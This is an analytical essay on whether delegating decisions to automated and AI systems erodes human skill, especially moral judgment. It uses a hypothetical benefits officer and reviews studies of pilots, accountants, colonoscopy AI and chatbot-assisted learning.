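Others doubt that deference is the real problem. Hills reports Paulina Sliwa's point that the standard examples involve people who don't know, say, whether it is wrong to kill the innocent. On Sliwa's view, their ignorance is alarming, but asking somebody is not wrong. In *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, Fileva (2022) argues that all the main explanations of what is wrong with deference fail, including those based on understanding and on virtue, although she defends a moderate objection to it.

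The officer can defer without being deskilled. On a busy afternoon she might accept a trusted colleague's view of a file that she could have judged well herself. And a deskilled officer may defer to nobody and confidently make bad decisions. Deferring can even be right for someone whose judgment is poor. Hills retells Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising the less obvious cases, and who ought to believe the women who point them out. If Hills is right that moral understanding takes practice, a habit of deferring could lead to deskilling, but her objection to deferring and Howell's would apply even to someone who had never lost any skill.

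### Blame, authority and courage

Sometimes a person takes the blame for a failure she had little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

An inquiry's finding that an operator missed a machine's mistake does not show that she had lost her skill, because she may never have had a real chance to use it. Vallor mentions weapons already in operation that give a human supervisor a fraction of a second to veto an attack, and expects that one person will supervise dozens or hundreds of drones at once. Even a soldier with excellent judgment could do little with it under those conditions. The blame people assign after a failure is therefore poor evidence of the operator's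 abilities.

Office software can leave people similarly exposed. In *From delegation to moral abdication*, Mühlhoff (2026) classifies uses of language models by how much judgment people hand over and how much control they keep over the information the model draws on. One of his cases is the termination of contracts in public administration. He argues that the interface and the institution's description of the tool can obscure how much judgment officials have delegated. An official who signs such a decision may be unable to justify it when someone complains. This could happen in her first week, even if her moral judgment is excellent.

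Losing legal authority is also different from moral deskilling. If a new regulation abolishes waivers for good cause, the officer loses her authority at once, but she can still recognise a deserving case as well as before. Parliament could restore her authority just as quickly. This loss of authority is the loss of control that Hovd finds in Braverman, and it may matter a great deal to the officer and her claimants even if nobody's judgment gets worse.

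An officer may also have the authority and the skill but lack the will to use them, perhaps because she no longer cares or is afraid of her manager. But the moral skill that matters for exceptional cases is the ability to notice and judge them, which a frightened officer can still have.

### A test with the machine switched off

To tell these possibilities apart, an agency could take the machine away, give people enough time and the authority to depart from the rule again, and see whether they notice exceptions as well as before. Medical researchers have already described part of this test. Greengrass proposes following the same clinicians over time and measuring how well they perform with the AI off. Germenis expects a training programme to counter technological deskilling to test whether clinicians can still do the task without assistance.

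A test in the benefits office might begin before the computer arrives, with officers reading a hundred closed files about late forms. A panel of experienced officers and appeal judges has classed ten of the files as exceptional, but nobody tells the officers how many exceptions there are or what to look for. Some years later, the same officers read another hundred files of similar difficulty with the screen off, the power to waive the deadline, and the same amount of time per file. Officers at an agency that never automated also take both tests. If their performance has declined just as much, the cause is probably something other than the computer, such as age or a harder second set of files.

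The agency has to count wrongly excused claimants as well as the exceptions an officer catches, because she could catch all ten by waiving the deadline in every file. A second round, in which someone points out the facts she missed, is also worthwhile. If she immediately says that the woman in hospital should keep her payment, she can still judge such cases, and only her ability to notice them has faded. The agency could also let her practise for an afternoon and test her again. If she is back to her old standard, she was just out of practice. Being out of practice matters little in an office that can spare the afternoon, but it would matter to someone who had to take over from a machine without warning.

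Humanising Machine Intelligence proposed a different experiment. Participants would make moral decisions themselves, or have a machine make some or all of them, and would then get an opportunity to cheat on a task. Almost everyone can see that cheating is wrong, so if people cheated more after automation, weaker motivation would be a more likely explanation than a loss of moral judgment. A laboratory session is also very short for a skill to fade.

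### Three officers with the same file

Suppose three officers each receive the file of the woman in hospital and stop her payment. For all three, the agency's statistics would show a missed deadline, a stopped payment and no waiver. The first officer does not see that the case is exceptional. The second sees it, but the regulations no longer let her do anything about it. The third sees it and is allowed to waive the deadline, but doesn't dare because her manager questions every waiver. The table shows how the test would distinguish them if the agency also asked each officer in confidence whether anything about the file is unusual.

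| Officer | Decision at work | Decision with the machine off, authority restored and time allowed | Answer in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot see the exception | Stops the payment | Stops the payment | Nothing unusual |
| Sees it but may not act | Stops the payment | Waives the deadline | She was in hospital |
| Sees it but does not dare | Stops the payment | Probably stops the payment | She was in hospital |

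Without the confidential question, the frightened officer would look deskilled. Even with the screen off, her manager would still be there, so she would probably go on stopping payments.

Only the officer who cannot see the exception might be morally deskilled, but her result alone does not prove that she is. If she used to pick out such cases, and similar officers who kept deciding them still do, lack of practice is the likely explanation. If she never could, she may be a case of never-skilling, or may have no talent for the work. An officer with automation bias would not appear in this row, because she would find the letter once the screen was off.

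The three officers also need different kinds of help. Changing the regulations would help the officer who is not allowed to act, and a more reasonable manager might be enough for the one who does not dare. Neither would help the officer who cannot see the exception, because she would not know there was anything to waive.

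## The argument that delegation erodes moral skill

An officer who used to pick out exceptional cases may stop doing so after ten years at a screen simply because she is out of practice. Vallor has done most to develop this explanation, first for soldiers and then, in a 2015 paper, for other kinds of work such as nursing. Applied to officials, the argument runs:

1. Recognising exceptional cases is a skill.
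2. People acquire this skill and keep it by practising on real cases.
3. Officials who delegate decisions to a machine lose that practice.
4. Nothing else they do makes up for it.
5. Therefore their skill at recognising exceptional cases declines, and newcomers do not acquire it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it could still be unimportant. The argument doesn't establish how fast the skill fades, and no one would notice if an officer lost a tenth of it over a thirty-year career. Delegation is also hard to assess in general, because some ways of delegating take away far more practice than others.

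### Why supervising is different from deciding

In the 2015 paper, Vallor writes that people usually acquire moral skills in "specific practices", under the right conditions and with enough repetition. According to Hovd, these conditions include having someone to copy, some motivation, and the mental and emotional resources to learn. *Rituals and Machines* (2019), which quotes the passage, concludes that a technology can deskill people by giving them fewer chances to practise or by depriving them of feedback. An officer who approves a computer's recommendations may handle as many files as before and still learn little from them. She may never have formed her own judgment of a case she refused, so when a tribunal overturns the refusal, it is correcting the computer's judgment.

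Vallor argues that supervising a machine's decisions takes a much narrower set of skills than making them. The 2015 paper goes further, requiring a supervisor to have "more experience and practical wisdom than the supervisee", in a passage that Hovd quotes. That is too strict as a general rule, since a head teacher can manage a physics teacher without knowing more physics. But the benefits officer has to overrule particular decisions, so she must be able to judge the case herself.

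She is unlikely to learn this by watching the computer. Vallor doubts that autonomous weapons could be models of virtue for soldiers, because they react too quickly and work too differently from a human mind. The officer has more time than a soldier to study the computer's decisions, but she does not learn what to look for in a letter by seeing that a payment was stopped.

Whether delegation removes the practice that matters depends on which part of the work people hand over. *Rituals and Machines* describes Vallor's example of robots that look after patients. Good carers know what a patient needs and also how to provide it in a comforting way, which they learn through experience with patients. If robots did all the caring, people would lose the chance to learn this. If robots did only the tasks that exhaust carers, the carers could spend more time with patients and might get more practice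 than before. A benefits agency has a similar choice. An officer still uses her judgment if a computer only works out how much to pay, but she loses her main opportunity to notice anything if it reads the letters the agency receives and shows her only the dates.

### The ironies of automation

Engineers encountered this problem long before anyone applied it to ethics. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined what happens to the people who run industrial plants once computers control the process. One irony is that designers automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, yet leave those operators the jobs the designers could not work out how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails.

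Operators who only monitor a plant are badly prepared to take over the controls. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new level of output with very few adjustments. A beginner overshoots and has to correct, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge points out that physical skills deteriorate without use, and that an expert who has spent years monitoring may therefore handle the controls like a beginner. The expert also usually takes over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than normal.

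Knowledge also fades, because people retrieve what they know less efficiently if they rarely use it. Bainbridge gives the example of a school subject that someone passed an exam in and has not thought about since. She adds that people develop a working knowledge of a plant only by using that knowledge and finding out whether it was right. If they learn the theory in a classroom without practical exercises, they will probably not understand or remember much of it.

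Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of operators who had once controlled them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. The same could happen in a benefits office, where for the first fifteen years after automation, the people catching the computer's mistakes might be officers who learned the job on paper files. A study in those years could find no deskilling, but it would be weak evidence about what happens after those officers retire.

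Monitoring is also hard to sustain. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching something for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Some employers try to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators who control a plant by hand do notice abnormal readings, though mainly on the instruments they are already using. This is probably the closest parallel with the benefits office, where the officer used to find letters from hospitals because she was reading the file to decide the case. If she no longer decides it, she has less reason to read the file.

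Some operators dislike losing the practice. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched it to manual control.

Two further ironies concern systems that work well. An employer installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, and then asks people to check those decisions. When the operator's decision differs from the computer's, it is unclear which one the employer should accept. The most successful systems rarely need anyone to step in, so their operators get little experience on the job and may need the greatest investment in training.

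Not all of this carries over to moral judgment. Much of the danger in a plant comes from time pressure, and Bainbridge says that people not under pressure can be impressive problem solvers. An officer can take an hour over a difficult file. But the officer is less likely than a plant operator to notice that a case needs judgment. A failing plant usually sets off an alarm or produces strange readings, while a payment the computer has wrongly stopped looks the same as one it has rightly stopped.

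*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), which proposes a framework for handing tasks to AI agents, applies Bainbridge's reasoning to current systems. As agents take over routine work, people step in only for complicated edge cases and serious failures. They remain accountable for the results but lack the awareness that routine work used to give them. The paper also warns that junior staff may never build expertise ("never-skilling"), because the narrow tasks they learn from are likely to be the first that employers give to AI. Ess (2025), an emeritus professor of ethics at the University of Oslo, expects that people will likewise fail to develop practical judgment, which he calls "no-skilling". He names judges and the civil servants who decide on benefits among those whom AI systems will replace. This is his forecast for 2035, and he hopes he is mistaken.

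### Verdicts without reasons

An officer might lose moral skill even if she still reads every file. The Humanising Machine Intelligence proposal, from a team led by the philosopher Seth Lazar, argues that people who defer to AI systems on moral questions will get used to verdicts without reasons, because these systems often deliver reliable verdicts without showing how they reached them.

The researchers imagine that a country's high court is replaced by an AI that rules for one side or the other but publishes no analysis. Legal scholars could no longer study why one side won, so they would try to predict how the system would rule next time. The researchers think this would greatly reduce skill in legal reasoning and that moral skill would suffer in the same way.

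Suppose the officer's computer recommends "waive" for some late forms and "stop payment" for others, without explanation. After a few months she realises that it usually recommends a waiver when the file contains a letter on headed paper and rarely does when the letter is handwritten. She can predict its recommendations quite well, but she has not learned whether a handwritten note from a claimant's neighbour is a good enough reason to accept a late form. In Hills's terms, she knows the answers but does not understand why they are right, and she gets no practice in working out the reasons.

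But predicting a system does not always replace moral thinking. If the computer's recommendations closely followed how much hardship each claimant had suffered, the best way to predict them would be to think about hardship, and the officer would be practising something very close to her old job. She learns the wrong thing when the system responds to features that merely tend to accompany hardship, such as headed paper. This is a realistic worry because, according to the proposal, AI systems can be overly sensitive to irrelevant properties of the things they classify.

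The argument also applies less well to systems that give reasons. Today's language models readily explain their answers, and an officer who weighed those explanations could learn from them. The explanations would not help her if she read only the last line, or if they did not match how the model reached its answers. Even a clear and accurate explanation might teach her less than finding the answer herself. Bainbridge cites memory research suggesting that people remember information better the more they have to think about its meaning. She wonders how much operators learn from a display so clear that they can take it in without thinking.

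### Mentors and a skill worth having

Vallor's argument is mainly about individuals and the cases they decide. Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, argues that people also need others to become skilled. Habituation, the slow process of acquiring a skill through practice, typically requires a mentor. The mentor shows the learner how to do the work and conveys that it is worth doing well, until the learner comes to value the skill herself. Colleagues, families and societies can have the same effect. Ferdman thinks people come to share this value much more easily when they do things together in person.

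A recruit to the benefits office could therefore handle plenty of cases and still learn badly. If she puts her questions to an AI assistant, she will spend less time with the officer at the next desk, who might have told her about refusing a claimant and still regretting it. Ferdman, writing about AI systems that help people plan their lives, adds that such a tool lacks a good mentor's sense of when to step back and let the user manage alone.

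Ferdman also describes how a loss of skill could lead to further loss. People learn to appreciate the higher levels of a skill by working towards them, so someone who has acquired it only superficially will not see what she is missing and will have little reason to improve. If enough people are in this position, society stops valuing the skill and nobody teaches it. The recruit in the benefits office might eventually become a manager, and because she had never seen an officer save a case by reading an old letter, she would find it hard to justify paying anyone to do so.

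This seems plausible for reading files carefully, which few people admire for its own sake, but less plausible for mercy. Claimants, journalists and voters will presumably go on objecting when an agency stops the payments of people in hospital. Public opinion could therefore preserve the sense that mercy matters, even if officials had become poor at recognising when to show it.

Hovd's view suggests that the officer could keep up her skill by practising at home. Ferdman accepts that delegation is harmless if people use the same capacities in other activities, and that some automation, such as the washing machine, only frees them from drudgery. But she worries about the cumulative effect of automating many tasks, even if one alone may do no harm. If the officer also lets an assistant organise her week, word her apologies and settle which of two friends to disappoint, she will get less practice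 at home too and could have few places left to practise.

### Two thousand files a year

A system that settles routine cases and refers the rest seems to avoid most of these problems, because people still decide the difficult cases. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate how such a system might affect an officer's practice.

Suppose an officer decides 2,000 cases a year, of which 20 are exceptional. Her agency then installs a system that settles 1,800 of the cases and refers the other 200 to her, each with a note giving the reason. The referrals include 12 of the exceptional cases. The system misses the other 8 and decides them by the usual rule.

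| | Officer's files before | Files referred to the officer | Files the system settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases a year | 2,000 | 200 | 1,800 |
| Exceptional cases | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Share that are exceptional | 1% | 6% | About 0.4% |

Exceptional cases have risen from 1% to 6% of what the officer sees, but they arrive already flagged, so she practises resolving them without practising noticing them. The note on one file reads "claimant in hospital on day thirty". The officer decides whether this excuses the delay, words the waiver and defends it to her supervisor. She never has to find a hospital letter in a file that looks like all the others.

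Finding such a letter partly depends on being open to surprise. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, observe that something important can catch people's attention even when they are not looking for it. Ferdman draws a related distinction between skills and habits. A skilled person controls when to begin an activity, while something in the surroundings triggers a habit. An officer who looks for hardship only when the system sends her a file is closer to having a habit.

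The 12 cases she sees are also a biased sample, because they are the kinds of exception that the system can recognise. She therefore gets practice at the exceptions for which the agency needs her least. If hospitals send the agency their admission dates, the system can refer people who were in hospital. It can't recognise that a man filed late because he was nursing his dying father, so he will be one of the 8 she doesn't see.

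She may not realise that anything is wrong, because she can handle all 12 cases well every year and never hear about the other 8 unless those claimants appeal. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* reports that recent writers on generative AI list an "illusion of competence" among the ways it could weaken people's ethical self-regulation. The officer's illusion would be understandable, because her record looks perfect to her.

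Suppose that after ten years the agency begins to doubt the system and asks her to check the files the system settled. Only one in 225 of them is exceptional, and none has a note explaining why. About one in seventeen of the files she usually sees is exceptional, and the reason is written on the front. If noticing exceptional cases is a skill that fades, the loss would show when she checks these files.

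### When referral gives better practice

A good defence of referral is that it gives the officer time to think about each case properly. At 2,000 cases a year, she was deciding about nine every working day, nearly all of them routine, and may have been skimming the files. If so, the system has taken away practice that was not doing her much good. With 200 cases a year, she has most of a day for each. Bainbridge accepts part of this reasoning, since she says that operators who deal with frequent alarms get a large amount of experience as part of their normal work.

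Wood and Rebera give another reason for referral. They treat judgment as a limited resource that fatigue, stress and overload can use up. When it runs out, people overlook information and make dangerous decisions, so sometimes a commander should rest, even if only by taking a nap. They conclude that she should consider handing tasks to an AI system when she would otherwise run out of judgment for the decisions that most need it. If she cannot inspect how the system works, they recommend this only as a last resort.

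Their reasoning is persuasive for a single bad day but less reassuring over a whole career. By their own account, experience lets a veteran decide quickly and with little effort where a novice would use up a great deal of judgment. Veterans get that experience by making decisions. If delegation leaves the next generation with less of it, each remaining decision will use up more of their judgment, and the agency will lose some of what it saved.

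The routine cases may also have taught the officer more than they seemed to. Humanising Machine Intelligence argues that people are good at extending their understanding to unfamiliar cases, but that they develop this expertise by engaging with simple ones. *Intelligent AI Delegation* likewise holds that people who see only edge cases will be badly equipped to handle them. Neither offers evidence for this, but it is plausible. An officer who has read hundreds of ordinary late forms knows how forgetful people usually behave, so she is more likely to notice when a claimant who has always been punctual goes silent. But she probably does not need 1,800 ordinary files a year to learn this, since each one after the first few hundred presumably teaches her very little.

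Referral can therefore be better training in resolving exceptional cases than the old job was, provided that enough of them reach the same person and she finds out how her decisions turned out. In the example, too few reach her. She used to have 20 exceptional cases a year in her files and now has 12, so she gets less practice at resolving them unless she used to overlook at least 8. She would get more practice if the agency pooled its referrals. If ten officers each had 2,000 cases a year and the agency kept only her to handle everything the system refers, she would again have 2,000 files a year, but 120 of them would be exceptional, six times as many as before. She could become very good at resolving them. However, the other nine officers would be gone, and the system would miss 80 exceptional cases a year across the ten caseloads, compared with 8 in hers alone.

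How much practice the officer gets at noticing exceptional cases depends heavily on what the note contains. If the system refers files without giving a reason, she has to work out which 12 of the 200 are exceptional. The rest might be there because of missing data or suspected fraud. She would see an exceptional case every few weeks, often enough to make careful reading feel worthwhile, and this might even be better practice than looking for 20 among 2,000. It is still easier than her old job in one respect, because she knows that something about each file led the system to refer it.

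An officer who spent ten years on ordinary files before the system arrived can compare each referral with the cases she remembers. A recruit who starts with referrals can't make that comparison, and may come to think that the typical claimant is either desperate or dishonest.

If the system misses almost no exceptional cases, or if the people it fails reliably complain, the agency mainly needs an officer who can resolve the cases that reach her, and referral trains her to do that. In the example, however, the system misses 8 cases out of 20, and many of those claimants may be unable to complain. The agency then needs an officer who can notice what the system overlooks, a skill she will not learn from the cases it sends her.

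## Evidence of skill loss in aviation, accounting, medicine and programming

To see whether skills fade, researchers have switched off the machine and tested airline pilots, doctors and volunteers solving fractions. None of the studies below measured moral skill, but they give some idea of which abilities fade, how fast, and how easily a researcher can mistake something else for a loss of skill.

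### Pilots who could fly but lost their place

Researchers were studying how quickly pilots lose their skills long before cockpits were automated. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots' hand-eye skills for reading the instruments and moving the controls had lasted surprisingly well, but the pilots were clearly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of which steps they had done and picturing where the aircraft was.

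Airline pilots fly often, but computers do much of the work. Casner and colleagues wanted to know whether years of flying with automation affect pilots in the same way as months without flying. They had 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, fly a simulator with different amounts of automation. A second pilot, working for the researchers, carried out routine tasks on request but never pointed out a mistake.

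The pilots still flew well by hand. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot where to steer) off. Yet when they approached the airport area by hand, with or without the flight director, they left their assigned course at most once in 48 attempts. They had more trouble breaking off a landing, which happens fast. In one of the hand-flying conditions, they strayed more than ten knots from the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions.

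Navigation went much worse. The researchers took away the computer that manages the route, so the pilots had to use radio beacons, which none of them still practised. Nearly all of them could tune the equipment and fly to a beacon. The serious errors came later, when they failed to go back to the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Four pilots read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it, seven misjudged when to break off the landing, and three went below the lowest permitted altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Casner told Inside Science, a science news service, that keeping a picture of the flight in one's head is "flat-out intellectual work".

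Finally, the researchers introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the warnings that would normally have announced them.

| Fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Pilots who checked other instruments | Pilots who left their altitude or heading, or set off the stall warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging behind | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Heading indicator skewed | 15 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
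| False airspeed on every display | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not follow it up. All five who failed to check the other altimeters left their assigned altitude. When the displayed airspeed was false, half of the pilots set off the stall warning four times or more. Pilots who said they sometimes practised such faults in training did no better, perhaps because airline training covers only a few familiar ones.

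About every two minutes, except during the faults, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and had much more trouble with the false airspeed. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their navigation skills if they follow what the computer is doing and lose them if they don't. The results fit this explanation, but inattentive people may navigate badly whether or not they have spent years with automation. Nobody had tested these pilots before they began using automation, and the study had no comparison group of pilots who still navigated by hand.

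Pilots' hand-flying skills fade to some extent. *Flying the Needles* (2016) describes a test in which 126 randomly chosen airline pilots flew an approach by hand using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make a few flights a month and use automation heavily, were less accurate than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. The comparison cannot separate the effect of automation from the effect of flying less often.

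The US Federal Aviation Administration later funded a study of the mental skills used in flying. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) compared eight pilots who were flying regularly with eight who had been away for six to twelve months and eight who had been away for one to two years. All flew a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles. Collecting information, combining it and making estimates seemed to fade more than planning, predicting and communicating. The pilots who had been away had forgotten some of what they knew about the flight computer and the autopilot, but they still remembered the terrain around Phoenix and the traffic at Los Angeles.

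These groups were very small, and the researchers were testing the effect of time away from flying, not automation. Half of the 24 pilots also had difficulty programming a holding pattern, and those who were flying regularly did no better than the others. If Lubold and colleagues had tested only the pilots who had been away, they might have blamed the difficulty on lost practice.

### Accountants after a decade of software

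An airline pilot can switch off the autopilot now and then, but a benefits officer who has accepted a computer's decisions for ten years may have had no chance to work without it. The closest parallel to the officer's situation comes from accounting. In 2018 the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team published a study of accountants who had used an automated system continuously for more than a decade. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), when the accountants lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their work.

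The system was not AI, so this kind of loss doesn't require recent or especially advanced technology. The accountants were experienced people who had forgotten something they once knew. But this is a single group, so we can't infer from it how common such losses are.

It is also unclear how much we can learn about judgment from the accountants' experience. The procedures they forgot sound similar to the ones that pilots forgot in 1971, and people can usually relearn a routine accounting task from a manual or a colleague. But no manual lists the exceptional cases that a benefits officer might miss. The more worrying parallel is that the accountants' employer presumably had no reason to suspect a problem while the software was getting the work done.

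### Colonoscopies on days without AI

The best-known evidence that AI causes deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that began using AI to spot these growths in late 2021. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the change, and in 22.4% of the 648 they did with the AI off in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average.

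The drop from 28.4% to 22.4% comes from comparing the period before the AI arrived with the period after. All four clinics introduced the system within a few weeks of each other, so no group of doctors carried on without it. Some papers wrongly call the study a randomised trial, but it only took place inside one, in which the date of the appointment determined whether the AI was on.

Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, when they do most of their looking, so they could not tell whether doctors had begun to hurry. The later patients were also slightly younger, and adenomas were more than twice as common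 in patients aged sixty or over as in younger ones. But more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. Yet Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about eight percentage points. This suggests that either the doctors had begun to look less carefully even when the AI was on, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation, and suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI because doctors in those trials also got worse at working without it. The second explanation seems at least as likely.

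The drop was also uneven. The clinic with the highest detection rate had the largest fall, 12 percentage points from 39.7%. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop small enough to be chance. Unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones whatever happens in between, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could explain the large falls at the best clinics.

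Outside experts also urged caution. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Margondai, Rader and colleagues note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) that doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of skill. But advanced adenomas are usually larger, and less watchful doctors would probably miss the small ones first.

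*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, describes a longer study that found no decline. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better at it, even when working without the AI. Weaker doctors neither improved nor declined. Some of the researchers had helped develop the system, and one centre may not be typical, but three years is a much better test of skill loss than three months.

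Even if the Polish drop was real, lack of practice is an unlikely cause. The doctors did nearly half of the later colonoscopies without AI, so they were still practising regularly. To argue that time did not distort their results, Budzyń and colleagues say that the skills of such experienced doctors would be unlikely to change much over a short period. This is also a reason to doubt that the doctors lost skill in three months.

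Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when using AI, and another in which doctors reading breast scans detected less when they expected computer support. If doctors had only become less attentive, rather than lost skill, they might recover within days, but their Polish study did not test this.

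Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more optimistic interpretation in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter that shares its title with the study. They argue that doctors are reallocating their skill. If AI reliably points out growths, doctors may watch each image less closely and put more effort into exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They claim that Budzyń and colleagues have shown this already happening, but the study does not show this because it did not measure whether doctors had improved at anything else. In their published reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their work as "hypothesis-generating" and call for rigorous trials. One of those co-authors, Yuichi Mori, still called for confirmation in the June 2026 article in Scientific American.

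### Fractions after the chatbot disappears

Effort can drop within minutes, which makes the drop easier to study in an experiment. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, beginning with easy ones such as 5/6 − 1/3. About half could ask a chatbot that had the solutions. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had lost the chatbot solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for people who had never had it.

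The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but anyone with the chatbot could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. They excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it, so more people who were bad at fractions remained in the AI group. Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and repeated the experiment with 667 people, who first took a short test without help. The gap shrank to six points, as people who had lost the chatbot solved 71% of the problems and the others solved 77%. The difference in skipping was small enough that it could have been due to chance. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, people again did worse after losing the AI.

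In the second experiment, how people used the chatbot seemed to affect their results, though they chose for themselves how to use it. The 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without a chatbot. The few who said they had not used it at all solved 89%, far more than the people who never had one. Having a chatbot but not using it is unlikely to improve arithmetic, so these people were probably more diligent to begin with, even though the groups had done about equally well on the short test.

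People don't forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes. Those without the chatbot had warmed up by working through a dozen problems and seeing the correct solution whenever they made a mistake, while many of the chatbot users had not. Some chatbot users may also have stopped trying once the help was gone, since their pay didn't depend on how many problems they solved.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, paid 124 participants for correct answers to logic puzzles in a session of just under an hour. In the middle part, two of the three groups could buy hints from a simulated AI, one at a low price and the other at a higher price. All three groups got better at the puzzles. The group with cheap hints improved least, but the statistical evidence for this was weak. After the hints were removed, the three groups were equally accurate,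 but the group that had been offered cheap hints took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group that never had hints.

People improved more if they spent more of their time thinking before asking for help. How often they asked made no clear difference. Wu and colleagues also found that people's scores with hints overstated how well they would do without them. An agency would likewise overestimate its officers' unaided skill if it judged them by decisions they made with the computer's help.

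### Programmers who learn less

Newcomers who rely on AI may not acquire a skill in the first place. In an experiment that Scientific American describes, Shen and Tamkin (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, gave 52 software engineers a basic programming task. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. In a quiz on what they had learned, the engineers with the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%. Those with the assistant did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people still need to check the code that AI writes.

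The engineers were randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant, so the assistant probably caused the difference. But the quiz tested only what they had learned from a single task, so it shows that those with the assistant learned less, not that they lost skills they already had. Margondai and colleagues say that causal evidence on deskilling in software engineering is still pending, but this is true only of the loss of existing skills. According to Wu and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin also identified ways of using the assistant that preserved learning, in which engineers stayed mentally engaged with the problem.

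Bastani and colleagues (2025), as reported by Liu and colleagues, found a similar effect in an experiment that let high-school students use GPT-4 while practising mathematics. The students later did worse without it, though a version designed as a tutor did less harm.

Earlier technology often did not erode people's skills. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which students who used calculators became better at calculation and problem solving. They also cite a review covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used more technology were less likely to develop cognitive impairment, though this may be partly because healthier people find technology easier to use. The calculator studies are more persuasive, but those students presumably still had a teacher who made them learn arithmetic, while a recruit in a benefits office may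 have nobody who makes her read the letters in a file.

### From technical skill to moral judgment

Medical researchers suggest that AI could also erode doctors' moral skills. *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*, by Natali, Marconi and colleagues, reviews 22 papers, four of which raise this concern. Germenis reports that another team lists moral deskilling alongside technical, cognitive and social kinds. The 22 papers are interviews, reviews, essays and opinion pieces. They are good evidence of what doctors and ethicists fear, but they do not measure whether any doctor has become less considerate or worse at seeing what a patient needs. For now, conclusions about moral skill have to rely on comparisons with technical work.

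The technical tasks differ from moral judgment in having right answers and mostly quick feedback. A pilot who drifts off altitude sets off an alert, and a laboratory can confirm whether a growth is an adenoma. A benefits officer gets little feedback of this kind, so she could get worse for years without realising it. Lubold and colleagues found that even pilots were sometimes wrong about what they had done.

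Poor feedback could also mean that the officer never learned to tell honest excuses from invented ones, and so has less skill to lose. In the Polish study, clinics that had found few adenomas beforehand declined less, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they had less room to get worse.

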